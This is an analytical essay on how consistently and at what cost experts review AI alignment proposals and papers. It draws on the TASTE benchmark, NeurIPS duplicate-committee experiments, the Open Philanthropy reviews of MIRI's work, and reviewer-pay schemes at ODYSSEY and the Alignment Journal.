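Here *p* is the agreement rate as a fraction, *r* is the correlation between two raters' scores, and the angle is in radians. Suppose each rater subtracts the second proposal's score from the first's. The raters agree on which proposal is better if the two differences have the same sign. If their scores follow a joint normal distribution, the differences also have correlation *r*, so *r* determines how often they share a sign.

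An agreement rate of 53% converts to a correlation of about 0.09, 59% to 0.28, and 68% to 0.54. The last correlation is very uncertain because it is based on 58 preferences. A simple 95% interval for the agreement rate is 56% to 80%, which corresponds to correlations of 0.19 to 0.81. Even that range is too narrow, because many of the preferences come from the same person or the same question.

The formula requires scores without ties and pairs drawn at random from one pool. TASTE's five-point scale produces many ties, and confident judgments are not a random sample. The 0.54 therefore describes the judgments researchers felt sure about, and researchers would probably do worse on a pair chosen at random.

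How often reviewers agree depends on the proposals as well as the reviewers. Baig and colleagues had already removed most of the weak drafts, and 72% of the scores were 2 or 3. When proposals differ so little in quality, even a small amount of noise can reverse the order of two of them. The same researchers would agree more often about a more varied set, so the 53% figure does not show that they are unable to tell a serious proposal from a hopeless one.

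### Why TASTE's human figure is 77%

Outsiders agreed with a researcher's preference between two proposals 83% of the time when the researcher was confident and had rated the proposals at least two points apart after discussion. Only 18 preferences met these conditions, about 3% of the 540 that four researchers could have expressed when comparing three proposals on each of 45 questions.

The rise from 68% to 83% doesn't require better reviewers. If one rater sees a large gap between two proposals, the other is more likely to agree about the order, even if both are as noisy as before. Under the bell-curve assumption, the chance of agreement is

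Φ(rd / √(1 − r²)),

where *d* is the gap in standard deviations of the score difference, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. In TASTE, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.3, so a two-point gap gives *d* = 1.5. With *r* = 0.54, the formula gives 83%, the same as the observed figure.

Before discussion, though, confident researchers who saw a two-point gap agreed with outsiders only 46% of the time, on 26 preferences. The rise to 83% after discussion is the best evidence in TASTE that discussion helps. It is unlikely to be due to chance, although it is the most striking of many comparisons. One possible explanation is that some of the confident researchers had misread a proposal and their discussion partners noticed.

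Eighteen pairs are too few for a benchmark, so Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions. They kept pairs that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence and after discussion. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The answers for 38 of these pairs come from one researcher's preferences.

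Often no single outsider had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew one outsider's score for each proposal and checked which was higher. This comparison matched the benchmark's answer 77% of the time on the 85 pairs without a tie. If they had removed surplus pairs at random instead of by a fixed rule, the figure could have been from 70% to 82%.

Baig and colleagues think 77% is slightly too low, because two people may use the scale differently. They found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs for which one outsider had scored both proposals. But they also tested their filters on the same judgments that went into the benchmark, which may make the figure too high.

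The 77% figure is a reasonable benchmark for AI models judging the same 92 pairs, where the best model scored 60%. But 77% would mislead a funder choosing between two plausible proposals. For an arbitrary pair from this pool, 53% is the better guide.

### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, summarise 129 disagreements and assign each a main cause.

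| Main cause | Share | What an organiser can do |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% | Match reviewers to topics, or run a small test |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Decide the weights in advance |
| Other | 19% | – |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Ask for a second look |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% | Supply a short reading list |
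| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Have the author rewrite it |
| Unclear how far the proposal should answer its question | 5% | Give clearer instructions |

The last four causes are removable and account for 37% of the disagreements. Different expectations and values account for 44%. These shares are approximate because a model coded the disagreements and each one can have several causes. For example, removing every misreading would not necessarily eliminate 17% of the disagreements, since the two people might still weigh novelty differently.

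In one example, two researchers reviewed three proposals on the same question about jailbreaks. One favoured the simplest, a direct check of whether jailbreak methods leave detectable traces in a model, because it was a natural first step. The other thought it merely carried out what the question asked, and preferred a proposal that built on earlier findings that jailbroken models sometimes lie. Each understood the other's reason. The first researcher softened a little and gave both proposals a 3, but neither researcher changed their ranking.

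An organiser can settle some differences in values by setting a rule. If a funder decides that novelty counts for a fifth of the total, reviewers can score it separately and leave the weighting to the funder. Differences in expectations are harder to settle. Somebody can eventually run an experiment to see whether an empirical proposal's technique generalises, but there may be no such experiment for conceptual work, so this kind of disagreement is likely to last longer there.

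### Two committees, the same papers

Machine-learning conferences have produced much larger samples. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence were programme chairs of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43, or 26%.

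In 2021 the chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the two committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but the decisions had not become visibly noisier.

Random decisions give a baseline for the split rate. If two committees each accept a share *a* of papers at random, they will split on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of them. In 2021 the average acceptance rate for the duplicated papers was 22.7%, so random committees would have split on 35.1%. The real committees split on about a third fewer papers than that.

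The split rate looks fairly low because both committees reject most papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 50.6%, but it accepted only 14.9% of those the first rejected. The choice of the best papers was close to arbitrary. One committee picked 29 papers for talks and special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A funder who can afford only a few of many good proposals may face the same difficulty.

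The conference correlations are between averages of several reviewers' scores, whereas TASTE compares individual reviewers. If each average covers three reviewers with independent and equally large noise, a correlation of *R* between averages implies a correlation of *R*/(3 − 2*R*) between two individuals. The table compares the figures, with † marking those calculated from the formulas here.

| Judgments compared | Correlation | Agreement on pairs |
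|---|---|---|
| TASTE, two researchers before discussion | 0.09† | 53% |
| TASTE, strong confidence after discussion | 0.54† | 68% |
| NeurIPS 2014, two committees' average scores | 0.55 | 69%† |
| NeurIPS 2021, two committees' average first scores | 0.575 | 70%† |
| NeurIPS 2021, two individual reviewers | 0.31† | 60%† |
| NeurIPS 2021, two co-authors ranking their joint papers | 0.50† | About 67% |

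Individual conference reviewers seem to agree more than TASTE's researchers did when working alone. The reviewers read finished papers instead of 250 words, and the papers probably varied more in quality. Still, 60% agreement is not high. Even co-authors, who knew the work far better than any reviewer, disagreed about a third of the time when they ranked their own joint papers.

Discussion made little difference at NeurIPS either. In 2021 the reviewers read the authors' replies and discussed each paper before giving final scores, but the correlation between committees' scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586.

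Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model to about 6,000 review scores from 2014. The model treats each score as the sum of three parts: one common to everyone who reviewed the paper, the reviewer's general severity, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. Once severity is removed, the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper is 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50.

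Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the 0.55 they found between committees. But 0.55 is a correlation between committee averages, and by the formula above it implies a correlation of only about 0.29 between two individuals on different committees. Reviewers apparently agreed more with their own committee than with the other one, perhaps because members of the same committee had influenced each other. So an organiser who measures agreement only among reviewers who have discussed the work with each other may overestimate reliability.

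After the 2021 conference, the committee members responsible for split papers could read the other committee's reviews. Their comments described the same causes of disagreement that Baig and colleagues give. Some committees valued a contribution differently, while others had missed an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or closely related earlier work. Respondents called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement in 48% of responses, stood by their own decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%. Beygelzimer and colleagues received comments on just 99 of the 203 papers, and the people who replied may have been more diligent than those who didn't.

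Authors' responses to the reviews may also have made the two decisions more likely to differ. Some authors put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy had the better scores, and for 50 papers they commented only on that copy.

Reviewers who agree can still be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence checked whether scores predicted later influence. Seven years later, the scores of accepted papers had no significant correlation with citations (0.05, on 414 papers). Among the rejected papers they could trace to other venues, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying the best ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, and a correlation is harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores are closer together.

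More recent work estimates noise without convening a second committee. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates pairs of committees using reviews from 2017 to 2025 at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. With three reviewers per paper, its simulation matches the split rate of NeurIPS 2021. That is a useful check, but a simulated committee can only be as realistic as the model used to simulate it.

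### Reviews of theoretical work on AI safety

The closest thing to a measurement of disagreement about conceptual work dates from 2016, when Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the mathematics of reasoning in advanced AI. Much of MIRI's work was about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check, such as the claim that some extremely distant digit of pi is a 7. Reviewers could check the proofs, but whether the theorems mattered for AI safety was a conceptual question.

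Open Philanthropy struggled to find people clearly qualified to judge this work. It asked MIRI to submit five of its best recent results, and recruited four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student to assess them. Four of the results were papers, and two advisers and one or two outsiders read each one. The fifth was still confidential, so only two people close to the process reviewed it. Afterwards the staff and advisers met for a day.

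Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers mostly doubted that the research would be crucial for safety. Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, but granted $500,000 for one year.

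The individual reviews disagree more than this summary suggests. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes three reviews of a paper about making predictions when the right answers arrive after long delays. One outside reviewer thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and another month or two to write a correct proof, while the other thought any competent graduate student could derive them in a day or two.

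These two reviewers also differed on facts. The first pointed to earlier work that already allowed unlimited delays, while the second knew of none. The first also found specific gaps in the proof of the main theorem. The second complained of loose argument but did not identify those gaps, and the adviser who reviewed the paper called its technical quality reasonable. All three thought the paper had little significance, so a single overall score would have shown close agreement and hidden that only one of them had found the gaps.

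Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, answered the reviews point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications that filled the gaps. But when the same reviewer suggested a simpler standard algorithm, Soares replied that the paper contained an example built to make that algorithm fail. The exchange improved the paper and tested the objections, which scores alone would not have done.

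Soares had written down predictions before seeing the reviews. For the paper on delays, Soares gave outside reviewers an 8% chance of calling it good, 57% of being lukewarm and 35% of calling it bad. The reviews fit that forecast, although Soares had also expected nobody to question the paper's correctness. For a paper on software that checks proofs about its own reasoning, Soares gave a 10% chance of a good outside review. The outside reviewer called it an important milestone and estimated that only about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately.

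MIRI had also warned that, without much longer conversations, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If so, a lukewarm review is only weak evidence about the work. But anyone could defend worthless research the same way, so the warning needs independent support.

MIRI (2016) reported, however, that two of the criticised papers had led directly to a more important result, logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and improving them over time. Open Philanthropy noted that Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic. He may have understood the work better than the other advisers, or people who find a subject promising may spend longer on it.

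A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) raised its support to $3.75 million over three years and gave two main reasons. One was a single, very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. The other was that it had since made more grants in the area, so a large one would look less like a special endorsement. Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the research on balance.

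The new reviewer was judging a newer and apparently stronger result, so this reversal isn't simply noise, but it still shows how much can depend on who reviews the work. If each qualified reviewer has a 10% chance of being enthusiastic about mediocre work, an organiser who asks twelve of them has a 72% chance of finding at least one enthusiast. A single glowing review is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people the organiser asked.

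### Measuring one's own reviewers

An organiser can estimate the noise in a review process with a modest amount of duplicated work:

1. Draw at least 30 items at random from the pile that reviewers really face. Hand-picked items may be easier or harder to tell apart than usual.
2. Give each item to two reviewers who do not confer, and preferably don't tell them which items belong to the test. Ask for a score out of ten, a confidence level and a one-sentence reason. For theoretical work, ask about correctness and importance separately.
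3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores, and the share of pairs that both reviewers put in the same order. Report the number of ties too. The same calculation works when different people review different items, as long as each item has two independent scores. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) measures agreement in this way across 46 conferences.
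4. Put a margin of error on the result. With 30 items and a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73, which means an agreement rate between 55% and 76%. With 100 items, it narrows to between 61% and 72%. Thirty items make 435 pairs, but the pairs reuse the same 30 items, so they contain much less information than 435 separate comparisons.
5. If the decision is yes or no, count the split decisions and compare them with 2*a*(1 − *a*) at the real acceptance rate.
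6. To test whether discussion helps, let some reviewers talk and score again, then compare their new scores with those of somebody who was not in the conversation. Look at confident judgments separately, but decide on any filter before seeing which one gives the best figure.
7. Go through the largest disagreements and note the cause of each. Correct the misreadings, supply the missing background, and then measure again on new items.

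## Counting the hours, the money and the wait

Giving each item to two reviewers doubles the cost of checking it, so an organiser needs to know what one verdict costs. In expert time, the cost per item is

number of reviewers × (time reading alone + time in discussion).

Multiplying the hours of work by an hourly rate gives the cost in money. The conversions below use $100 an hour, only as a round figure for the arithmetic. The wait is separate, because a review that takes six hours of work can still take a month to arrive.

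### Quick ratings

The researchers who scored proposals for TASTE worked through its 45 questions in nine groups of five, with three proposals per question. Baig and colleagues allowed each researcher 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion per group, and assigned four researchers to every question. The total is

9 groups × 4 researchers × 150 minutes = 5,400 minutes, or 90 hours.

That is 40 minutes of expert time, or about $67, for each of the 135 proposals. The estimate assumes everyone used all the time allowed. The researchers skipped only nine of the 1,080 overall scores they could have given before and after discussion. The 90 hours exclude recruitment, reading the instructions, and generating the proposals.

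Finding the better proposal can take a lot of expert time even when each score is quick. If *k* reviewers' scores correlate at *r*, the reliability of their average is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The scores of TASTE's researchers correlated at about 0.09 before discussion. At that rate, it would take about ten researchers to reach a reliability of 0.5, or an hour of expert time per proposal at six minutes each. The number needed is very uncertain. Three reviewers might be enough, or no number might be, because the researchers' 53% agreement is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

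Experts spent 36 of the 90 hours on discussion, which mainly helped to identify the judgments that other researchers shared. The total comes to almost an hour of expert time for each of the 92 pairs in the finished benchmark.

Baig and colleagues also collected preferences between longer proposals, of about 500 words, without discussion or confidence ratings, and agreement was again around 50%. They concluded that the reviewers would have needed more time as well as a discussion. That is plausible, but they did not repeat the comparison with more time.

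The ratings in LMCA took more time per item. In the test where four to six people rated each of 52 critiques, the raters produced 274 first ratings. Cooper and colleagues give an average of 5 to 15 minutes per rating for short texts, so the first ratings took 23 to 69 person-hours. The two meetings lasted 7 to 8 hours in total. If all six raters attended both, the meetings added 42 to 48 person-hours, bringing the total to between 1.2 and 2.2 person-hours per critique. If only the four people who rated everything attended, the total was about 1 to 1.9 person-hours per critique. Both estimates leave out the written discussion and Cooper's rechecking of her own scores.

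Meetings therefore took 32 to 55 minutes of expert time per critique. Even if Cooper's recheck took as long as her first rating, it would have taken only 5 to 15 minutes per critique, so an organiser with little money should try a recheck before a meeting.

Even quick ratings can add up to a lot of time for one person. Cooper rated 1,445 critiques in the August 2026 version of LMCA. At 5 to 15 minutes each, that is 120 to 360 hours, or three to nine weeks of full-time work.

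### Paying for a full referee report

In April 2026, the founders of the Alignment Journal planned to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable. They estimated that a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries, so review at $3,000 per paper would add 1.5% to 6% to that cost.

They also gave a tentative formula. A reviewer would get $100 plus $20 per page, not counting appendices, and an excellent review would double this amount. There would be a further $100 for each week before the four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the public assessment that accompanies an accepted paper. For a 20-page paper, two reviewers might earn:

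| | Ordinary review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with public assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Base and page rate | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for quality | – | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Public assessment | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

Two reviewers at the lower amount and one at the higher would cost $2,700, close to the planned average.

Whether the formula rewards speed or quality more depends on the paper's length. For 20 pages, an excellent review on the deadline earns $1,000, while an ordinary review three weeks early earns $800. For five pages, the excellent review earns $400 and the early one $500. The two amounts are equal at ten pages, so for shorter papers the formula gives reviewers more reason to hurry than to be thorough. This is a poor incentive for conceptual work, because a five-page argument may need days of thought.

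The page rate has a similar weakness, because hourly pay depends on how long the review takes. A reviewer who spends six hours on a 20-page paper for $600 earns $100 an hour, and one who spends 20 hours on it earns $30. The founders argue that, for a given quality of review, the work grows roughly in proportion to length. They accept that a page rate would lead editors on a budget to favour short papers, since long papers with small results waste reviewers' effort. They also say that pay could reflect difficulty. An organiser commissioning reviews mainly of arguments could instead agree on a number of hours with each reviewer.

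The Alignment Journal may ask editors, authors or other reviewers to decide which reviews are excellent. Authors have a stake in the decision, and judging a review of a conceptual paper is itself a conceptual judgment, so this part of the pay will be noisy too.

The founders had already tried paying reviewers at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on alignment theory in the ILIAD series. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the public assessment, with no bonus for speed or length. Reviewing a paper cost about $850, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, plus the assessment.

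The table lists these costs. Amounts with an asterisk are expert hours converted at $100 an hour, and the others are payments to reviewers.

| Verdict | Expert time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| LMCA: one person's rating of a short critique | 5–15 minutes | $8–25* |
| TASTE: one researcher's score, without discussion | 6 minutes | $10* |
| TASTE: four researchers' scores, with discussion | 40 minutes | $67* |
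| LMCA: four to six raters, with discussion | 1–2.2 hours | $100–220* |
| Conference paper at ODYSSEY | – | About $850 |
| Paper at the Alignment Journal, as planned | – | About $3,000 |
| DeepMind's safety case, with six reviewers | About 640 hours | $64,000* |

The last row assumes 160 working hours in a month.

### Making a review useful to more readers

Most of what reviewers learn normally stays in confidential reports. The public assessments, which the founders first called reviewer abstracts, let other readers benefit from the time reviewers spent. ODYSSEY instructed reviewers to write 150 to 500 words to help readers decide whether to read the paper. Reviewers had to describe a paper's deficiencies instead of calling it weak, so that readers could judge for themselves.

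One of ODYSSEY's papers, by Abram Demski, is about updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning its situation. Demski's abstract describes a new attempt to prove when such an agent would have no reason to modify itself. The reviewer, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, wrote that the more significant contribution might be a definition of a "fair" decision problem, one that can penalise an agent only for its pattern of decisions. He also warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". The review lets readers who want new theorems skip the paper and gives those who compare decision theories a reason to read it.

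The assessment of a paper on neural networks with random weights is just as useful. The paper shows when such networks behave like random functions. The anonymous reviewer calls this useful but "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", which tells a specialist how much is new.

Authors can object to the wording of an assessment, and can withdraw the paper if they can't reach a compromise. The founders of the Alignment Journal had worried about such conflicts at ODYSSEY, but very few arose. That is encouraging, although authors whose papers have just been accepted have little reason to object.

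Suppose three reviewers spend ten hours each on a paper that 100 researchers would otherwise read for an hour. If the assessment persuades 40 of them to skip it, the review saves ten hours overall. Reviewing rejected papers makes the calculation less favourable, because the journal publishes assessments only of papers it accepts. If it sent three papers to reviewers for each one it accepted, the reviews would cost about $9,000 per published paper.

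### How long a verdict takes

There are few measurements of how long theoretical alignment work waits for review and publication. One comes from the first ILIAD conference, which ended in early September 2024. Its organisers took more than eight months to publish nine workshop papers. Their account, *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), calls this far too long and says that two months should be the maximum. The organisers had little experience of running reviews, and other work took priority. They also randomly assigned each submitter two other papers to review, so people often judged work outside their expertise.

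At ODYSSEY, reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to reply after the conference. The founders of the Alignment Journal wonder whether they should tie pay to the speed of the whole conversation, but acknowledge that conference deadlines may have motivated the first reports. Deadlines seem more likely than pay to explain the prompt reports, since ODYSSEY paid nothing extra for speed. By April 2026 the organisers had not yet sent the payments or asked reviewers what they thought of them, and there was no unpaid group for comparison. The trial therefore provides a price for reviews but little evidence on whether pay makes reviewers faster.

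*The Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026) announced on 22 October that it was open for submissions. Its home page promises reviewers a bonus for being early, and has listed four papers under review. Together the papers needed nine reviewers and had three, and two of the papers had none. This may only mean that the papers were new. But finding reviewers is part of the wait, because nobody can work to a four-week deadline until they have agreed to write the report. The journal intends to publish aggregated data about its process, which could show how long each stage takes.

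Submission deadlines also cause delays. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) used to review papers once a year for its conference, and announced in October that it would accept them all year round. If researchers finish papers at random times, a yearly deadline adds an average of six months before review starts. It also affects the quality of the reviews because, the editors explain, a conference that assigns all its reviewers at once ends up choosing them by availability and not necessarily by expertise.

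Delay matters most when each step of the work depends on the one before. Suppose a researcher proposes a definition of deception and a reviewer finds a counterexample. The researcher needs a month to repair the definition and whatever depends on it, then sends it back. If every report takes a month, each correction takes two months, and the researcher can make six in a year. In general, the number of corrections a year is

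12 / (months waiting + months revising).

| Wait for each report | Complete rounds a year, with a month for each revision |
|---|---|
| One day | 11 |
| One month | 6 |
| Two months, the ILIAD organisers' maximum | 4 |
| Three months, as for DeepMind's safety case | 3 |
| Eight months, as for the first ILIAD papers | 1 |

At $600 per report, six rounds a year with one reviewer cost only $3,600, but spending more would not add a seventh round unless it shortened the wait. Even if an AI system cut the revision from a month to an hour, a one-month wait for each report would still limit the researcher to about 12 rounds a year.

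The researcher can work on something else while waiting, so a slow review delays one line of thought more than it reduces the researcher's total output. The researcher could also keep building on the unreviewed definition. If reviewers overturn such definitions 30% of the time, the researcher will lose, on average, about 30% of the work done while waiting. That risk is often reasonable for a one-month wait, but less so for eight months, because more work would depend on the same mistake.

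Six hours of reviewing takes up less than 4% of the working time in four weeks, and for the rest of that time the paper waits while the reviewer does other work. Organisers can therefore shorten the wait without asking for more hours. The Alignment Journal plans to let reviewers ask clarifying questions before they write a first report, so that they don't waste time criticising claims the author never made. This could help, since misreadings caused 17% of the disagreements in TASTE. The journal also wants authors and reviewers to reply to each other directly, as on a private forum, without an editor passing on every message.

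An organiser can book reviewers' time in advance for short items. Each researcher spent two and a half hours on a group of 15 TASTE proposals. If four reviewers kept the same afternoon free every week and no more than 15 proposals arrived each week, a proposal would wait half a week on average.

### What pay can and cannot buy

Pay can lead reviewers to give a review higher priority and can make a second careful reading worth their time. The Alignment Journal's founders also hope pay will persuade experts who doubt a new journal that reviewing for it won't waste their time. These effects are plausible, but ODYSSEY did not isolate any of them.

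Paying reviewers can also cause problems. Reviewers may dispute an editor's view of their work or suspect that favourable reviews earn more. ODYSSEY's organisers promised to pay for both positive and negative reviews, which is a sensible minimum. Editors may reward their friends, and outsiders may see the payments as another way for researchers to take charitable money for themselves. The founders expect to adjust the scheme, or drop it if it does harm.

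Some of the most qualified people cannot accept payment for reviews. The Alignment Journal expects this group to include most staff of government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US national laboratories, as well as foreign graduate students on education visas. It plans to let them direct their fee to a charity, but admits that this is a much weaker incentive. Paying for a student's travel instead does not generally solve the problem, because US tax and visa rules usually treat that as compensation too.

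Higher fees will not quickly produce more people who can judge the work. If five people understand a subject well enough to review a paper on it, doubling the fee may persuade more of them to accept, but a sixth would still need years to learn the subject. Reviewers are scarce in established fields too. Cook and Reuter (2026), who edit a journal of evolutionary biology, describe in *Peer Review Week at JEB* how growing numbers of manuscripts compete for a finite pool of academics who are already short of time. If one journal pays more, it may get its reviews sooner while another journal waits longer.

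Higher fees could persuade existing experts to review more, but only until they reach the limit of their reviewing time. The founders of the Alignment Journal think researchers should spend between zero and a quarter of their working hours on reviewing, and that full-time reviewers who had given up research would be a bad outcome. A quarter of a 40-hour week is ten hours, which is enough for 60 proposals at TASTE's pace of ten minutes each, including discussion, but for only one paper that takes ten hours to review.

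The reviewers are also the field's own researchers, so reviewing takes time from their research. That loss may be larger than any cost in the budget, and a fee compensates the reviewer without replacing the lost research. Unpaid review takes time from research too. FORRT's *Diamond Reviewer Pledge* cites an estimate that researchers in the United States gave $1.5 billion worth of their time to peer review in 2020.

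Editing takes the same people's time. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the Alignment Journal's eight senior editors, also leads a research programme that seeks provable guarantees for safe AI agents, and editing reduces the time available for it. Under the April plans the journal pays its reviewers but not its editors, so the $3,000 per paper leaves out the editors' work.

Thirty hours of review can still be a good use of time for a paper written by people. At $100 an hour, a paper that costs $50,000 to $200,000 takes 500 to 2,000 hours of work, so the review adds little time and is worthwhile if it catches a serious mistake. When an AI system writes a proposal in a few minutes, review takes far longer than the writing, because judging the proposal still takes as much expert time.

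## Spending scarce reviewer hours on many AI-written proposals

The forum post *Automated Alignment Research, Abductively* describes using AI to write alignment papers in bulk and discusses the harder problem of finding the good ones. It suggests that voters could pick winners, annotators could propose revisions and a committee could approve the results. AI systems might fill some of these roles, but the post says people will probably still have to take part. More proposals are useful only if somebody can tell which ones are good, and a simple model shows how much this limits progress.

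### Choosing one proposal with 100 reviews

Suppose a lab wants to fund one proposal and has enough reviewer time for 100 reviews. The quality of the proposals follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each review's score is the proposal's quality plus random noise that is independent across reviews. The reliability of a single review, ρ, is 1/(1 + the variance of the noise), so a ρ of 0.25 means the noise has a variance of 3.

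Averaging *k* reviews of the same proposal divides the variance of the noise by *k*, which gives the formula already used for TASTE's scores:

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, named after two psychologists who published it separately in 1910.

If the lab reads *n* proposals and funds the one with the highest average score, the expected quality of its choice is

√ρₖ × E[max of n].

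Here E[max of n] is the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 2.51 for 100 draws, 1.97 for 25 and 1.54 for 10. The factor √ρₖ is the correlation between a proposal's average score and its quality, and it is needed because the highest-scoring proposal is usually both good and lucky in its reviewers.

For example, the lab could read 25 proposals four times each. With ρ = 0.25, the reliability of the average is 1/1.75, or 0.57. Multiplying its square root, 0.756, by 1.97 gives an expected quality of 1.49 standard deviations above average. The table compares other ways to use the same 100 reviews.

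| Reading plan | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 proposals, once each | 0.79 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 50 proposals, twice each | 0.96 | 1.42 | 1.84 |
| 25 proposals, four times each | 1.09 | 1.49 | 1.76 |
| 10 proposals, ten times each | 1.12 | 1.35 | 1.47 |
| 5 proposals, twenty times each | 0.97 | 1.08 | 1.13 |

The noisier the reviews, the fewer proposals the lab should read. At ρ = 0.1, close to what TASTE's researchers achieved before discussion, reading ten proposals ten times each is much better than reading all 100 once. At ρ = 0.5, two readings per proposal are enough. Individual NeurIPS reviewers in 2021 had a ρ of about 0.31, so 0.25 is a reasonable middle case.

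Suppose AI systems raise the supply from 100 proposals to 1,000, while the lab can still do only 100 reviews. If the new proposals are as good as the old ones, the best plan at ρ = 0.25 is still to read about 25 proposals four times each and leave the other 975 unread. The expected quality is still 1.49. The best of 1,000 proposals averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100, but the lab is no more likely to find proposals that good.

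More reviews do help. With ten times the budget, or 1,000 reviews, the lab could read all 1,000 proposals once each and expect 1.62. It should instead read 100 of them ten times each and leave the other 900 unread, which raises the expected value to 2.20.

When ρ is 0.1 or 0.25, the lab can also beat every plan in the table by reading in two rounds, so that reviewers spend less time on proposals that already look poor. It could read 60 proposals once, then read the ten highest-scoring ones four more times each. This also uses 100 reviews, but the expected quality rises to about 1.7 at ρ = 0.25 and about 1.3 at ρ = 0.1.

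### What the model leaves out

The bell curve may understate the value of rare, excellent ideas. Suppose one proposal in 200 is a breakthrough, four standard deviations above average. If the lab reads 100 proposals once each, it has a 39% chance of having at least one breakthrough among them, compared with 12% if it reads 25 proposals four times each. But a single reading at ρ = 0.25 is so noisy that a lone breakthrough would get the top score among the 100 only about 30% of the time, compared with about 90% among the 25. The lab therefore funds a breakthrough about 14% of the time if it reads widely and 11% if it reads carefully. This small advantage for wide reading grows if reviewers can recognise a breakthrough at a glance.

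The model also counts a bad choice as only a missed opportunity. That may be fair for research proposals, where the lab usually loses only time and money, but it is less fair for an argument that a system is safe, because a lab that wrongly accepts one may deploy a dangerous system. At ρ = 0.25, the winner has about an 8% chance of being worse than the average proposal if the lab reads 100 proposals once each, but less than 3% if it reads 25 four times each. A lab that wants to avoid bad choices should therefore read fewer proposals, more carefully, than a lab that only wants to find good ones.

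The formula also makes the generous assumption that noise is independent across readings. Bowkis and colleagues expect that training AI agents to satisfy human reviewers will leave mainly the mistakes those reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, extra readings would help less than the formula implies.

The model also leaves out learning. A reviewer who reads 100 proposals may get better at spotting a recurring flaw, and might tell the authors about it so the next batch improves. Reviews of rejected proposals would then have some value. Reviewers can also tire or grow cynical after reading many weak proposals, which may make their later scores noisier.

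### How many people can review conceptual work

Nobody has counted the people qualified to review conceptual alignment work. The closest substitutes are counts of the people who do such work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety has the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers, and that policy, advocacy and other non-technical work has about 500. These are rough guesses from team pages, LinkedIn and published research. The active organisations it lists under agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they reason) and theoretical safety research have only about 12 full-time workers in total.

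That figure certainly undercounts the people who can judge conceptual work, because the list puts each organisation in one category. For example, it counts all of Google DeepMind's safety staff as doing miscellaneous research. One commenter noticed that the estimates for past years had been revised upward, and inferred that the current total might be 50–100% too low. But part of that revision occurred because the new estimates assume that each organisation has always had its present staff.

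Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) divides the field by research agenda instead. Its estimates for eight theoretical agendas add up to between 14 and 73 full-time workers. These agendas include attempts to prove what a safety process would guarantee with unlimited resources, and to build a theory of the concepts that AI systems learn. The total could be too high because some people appear under several agendas, or too low because Arb Research gives no number for agent foundations.

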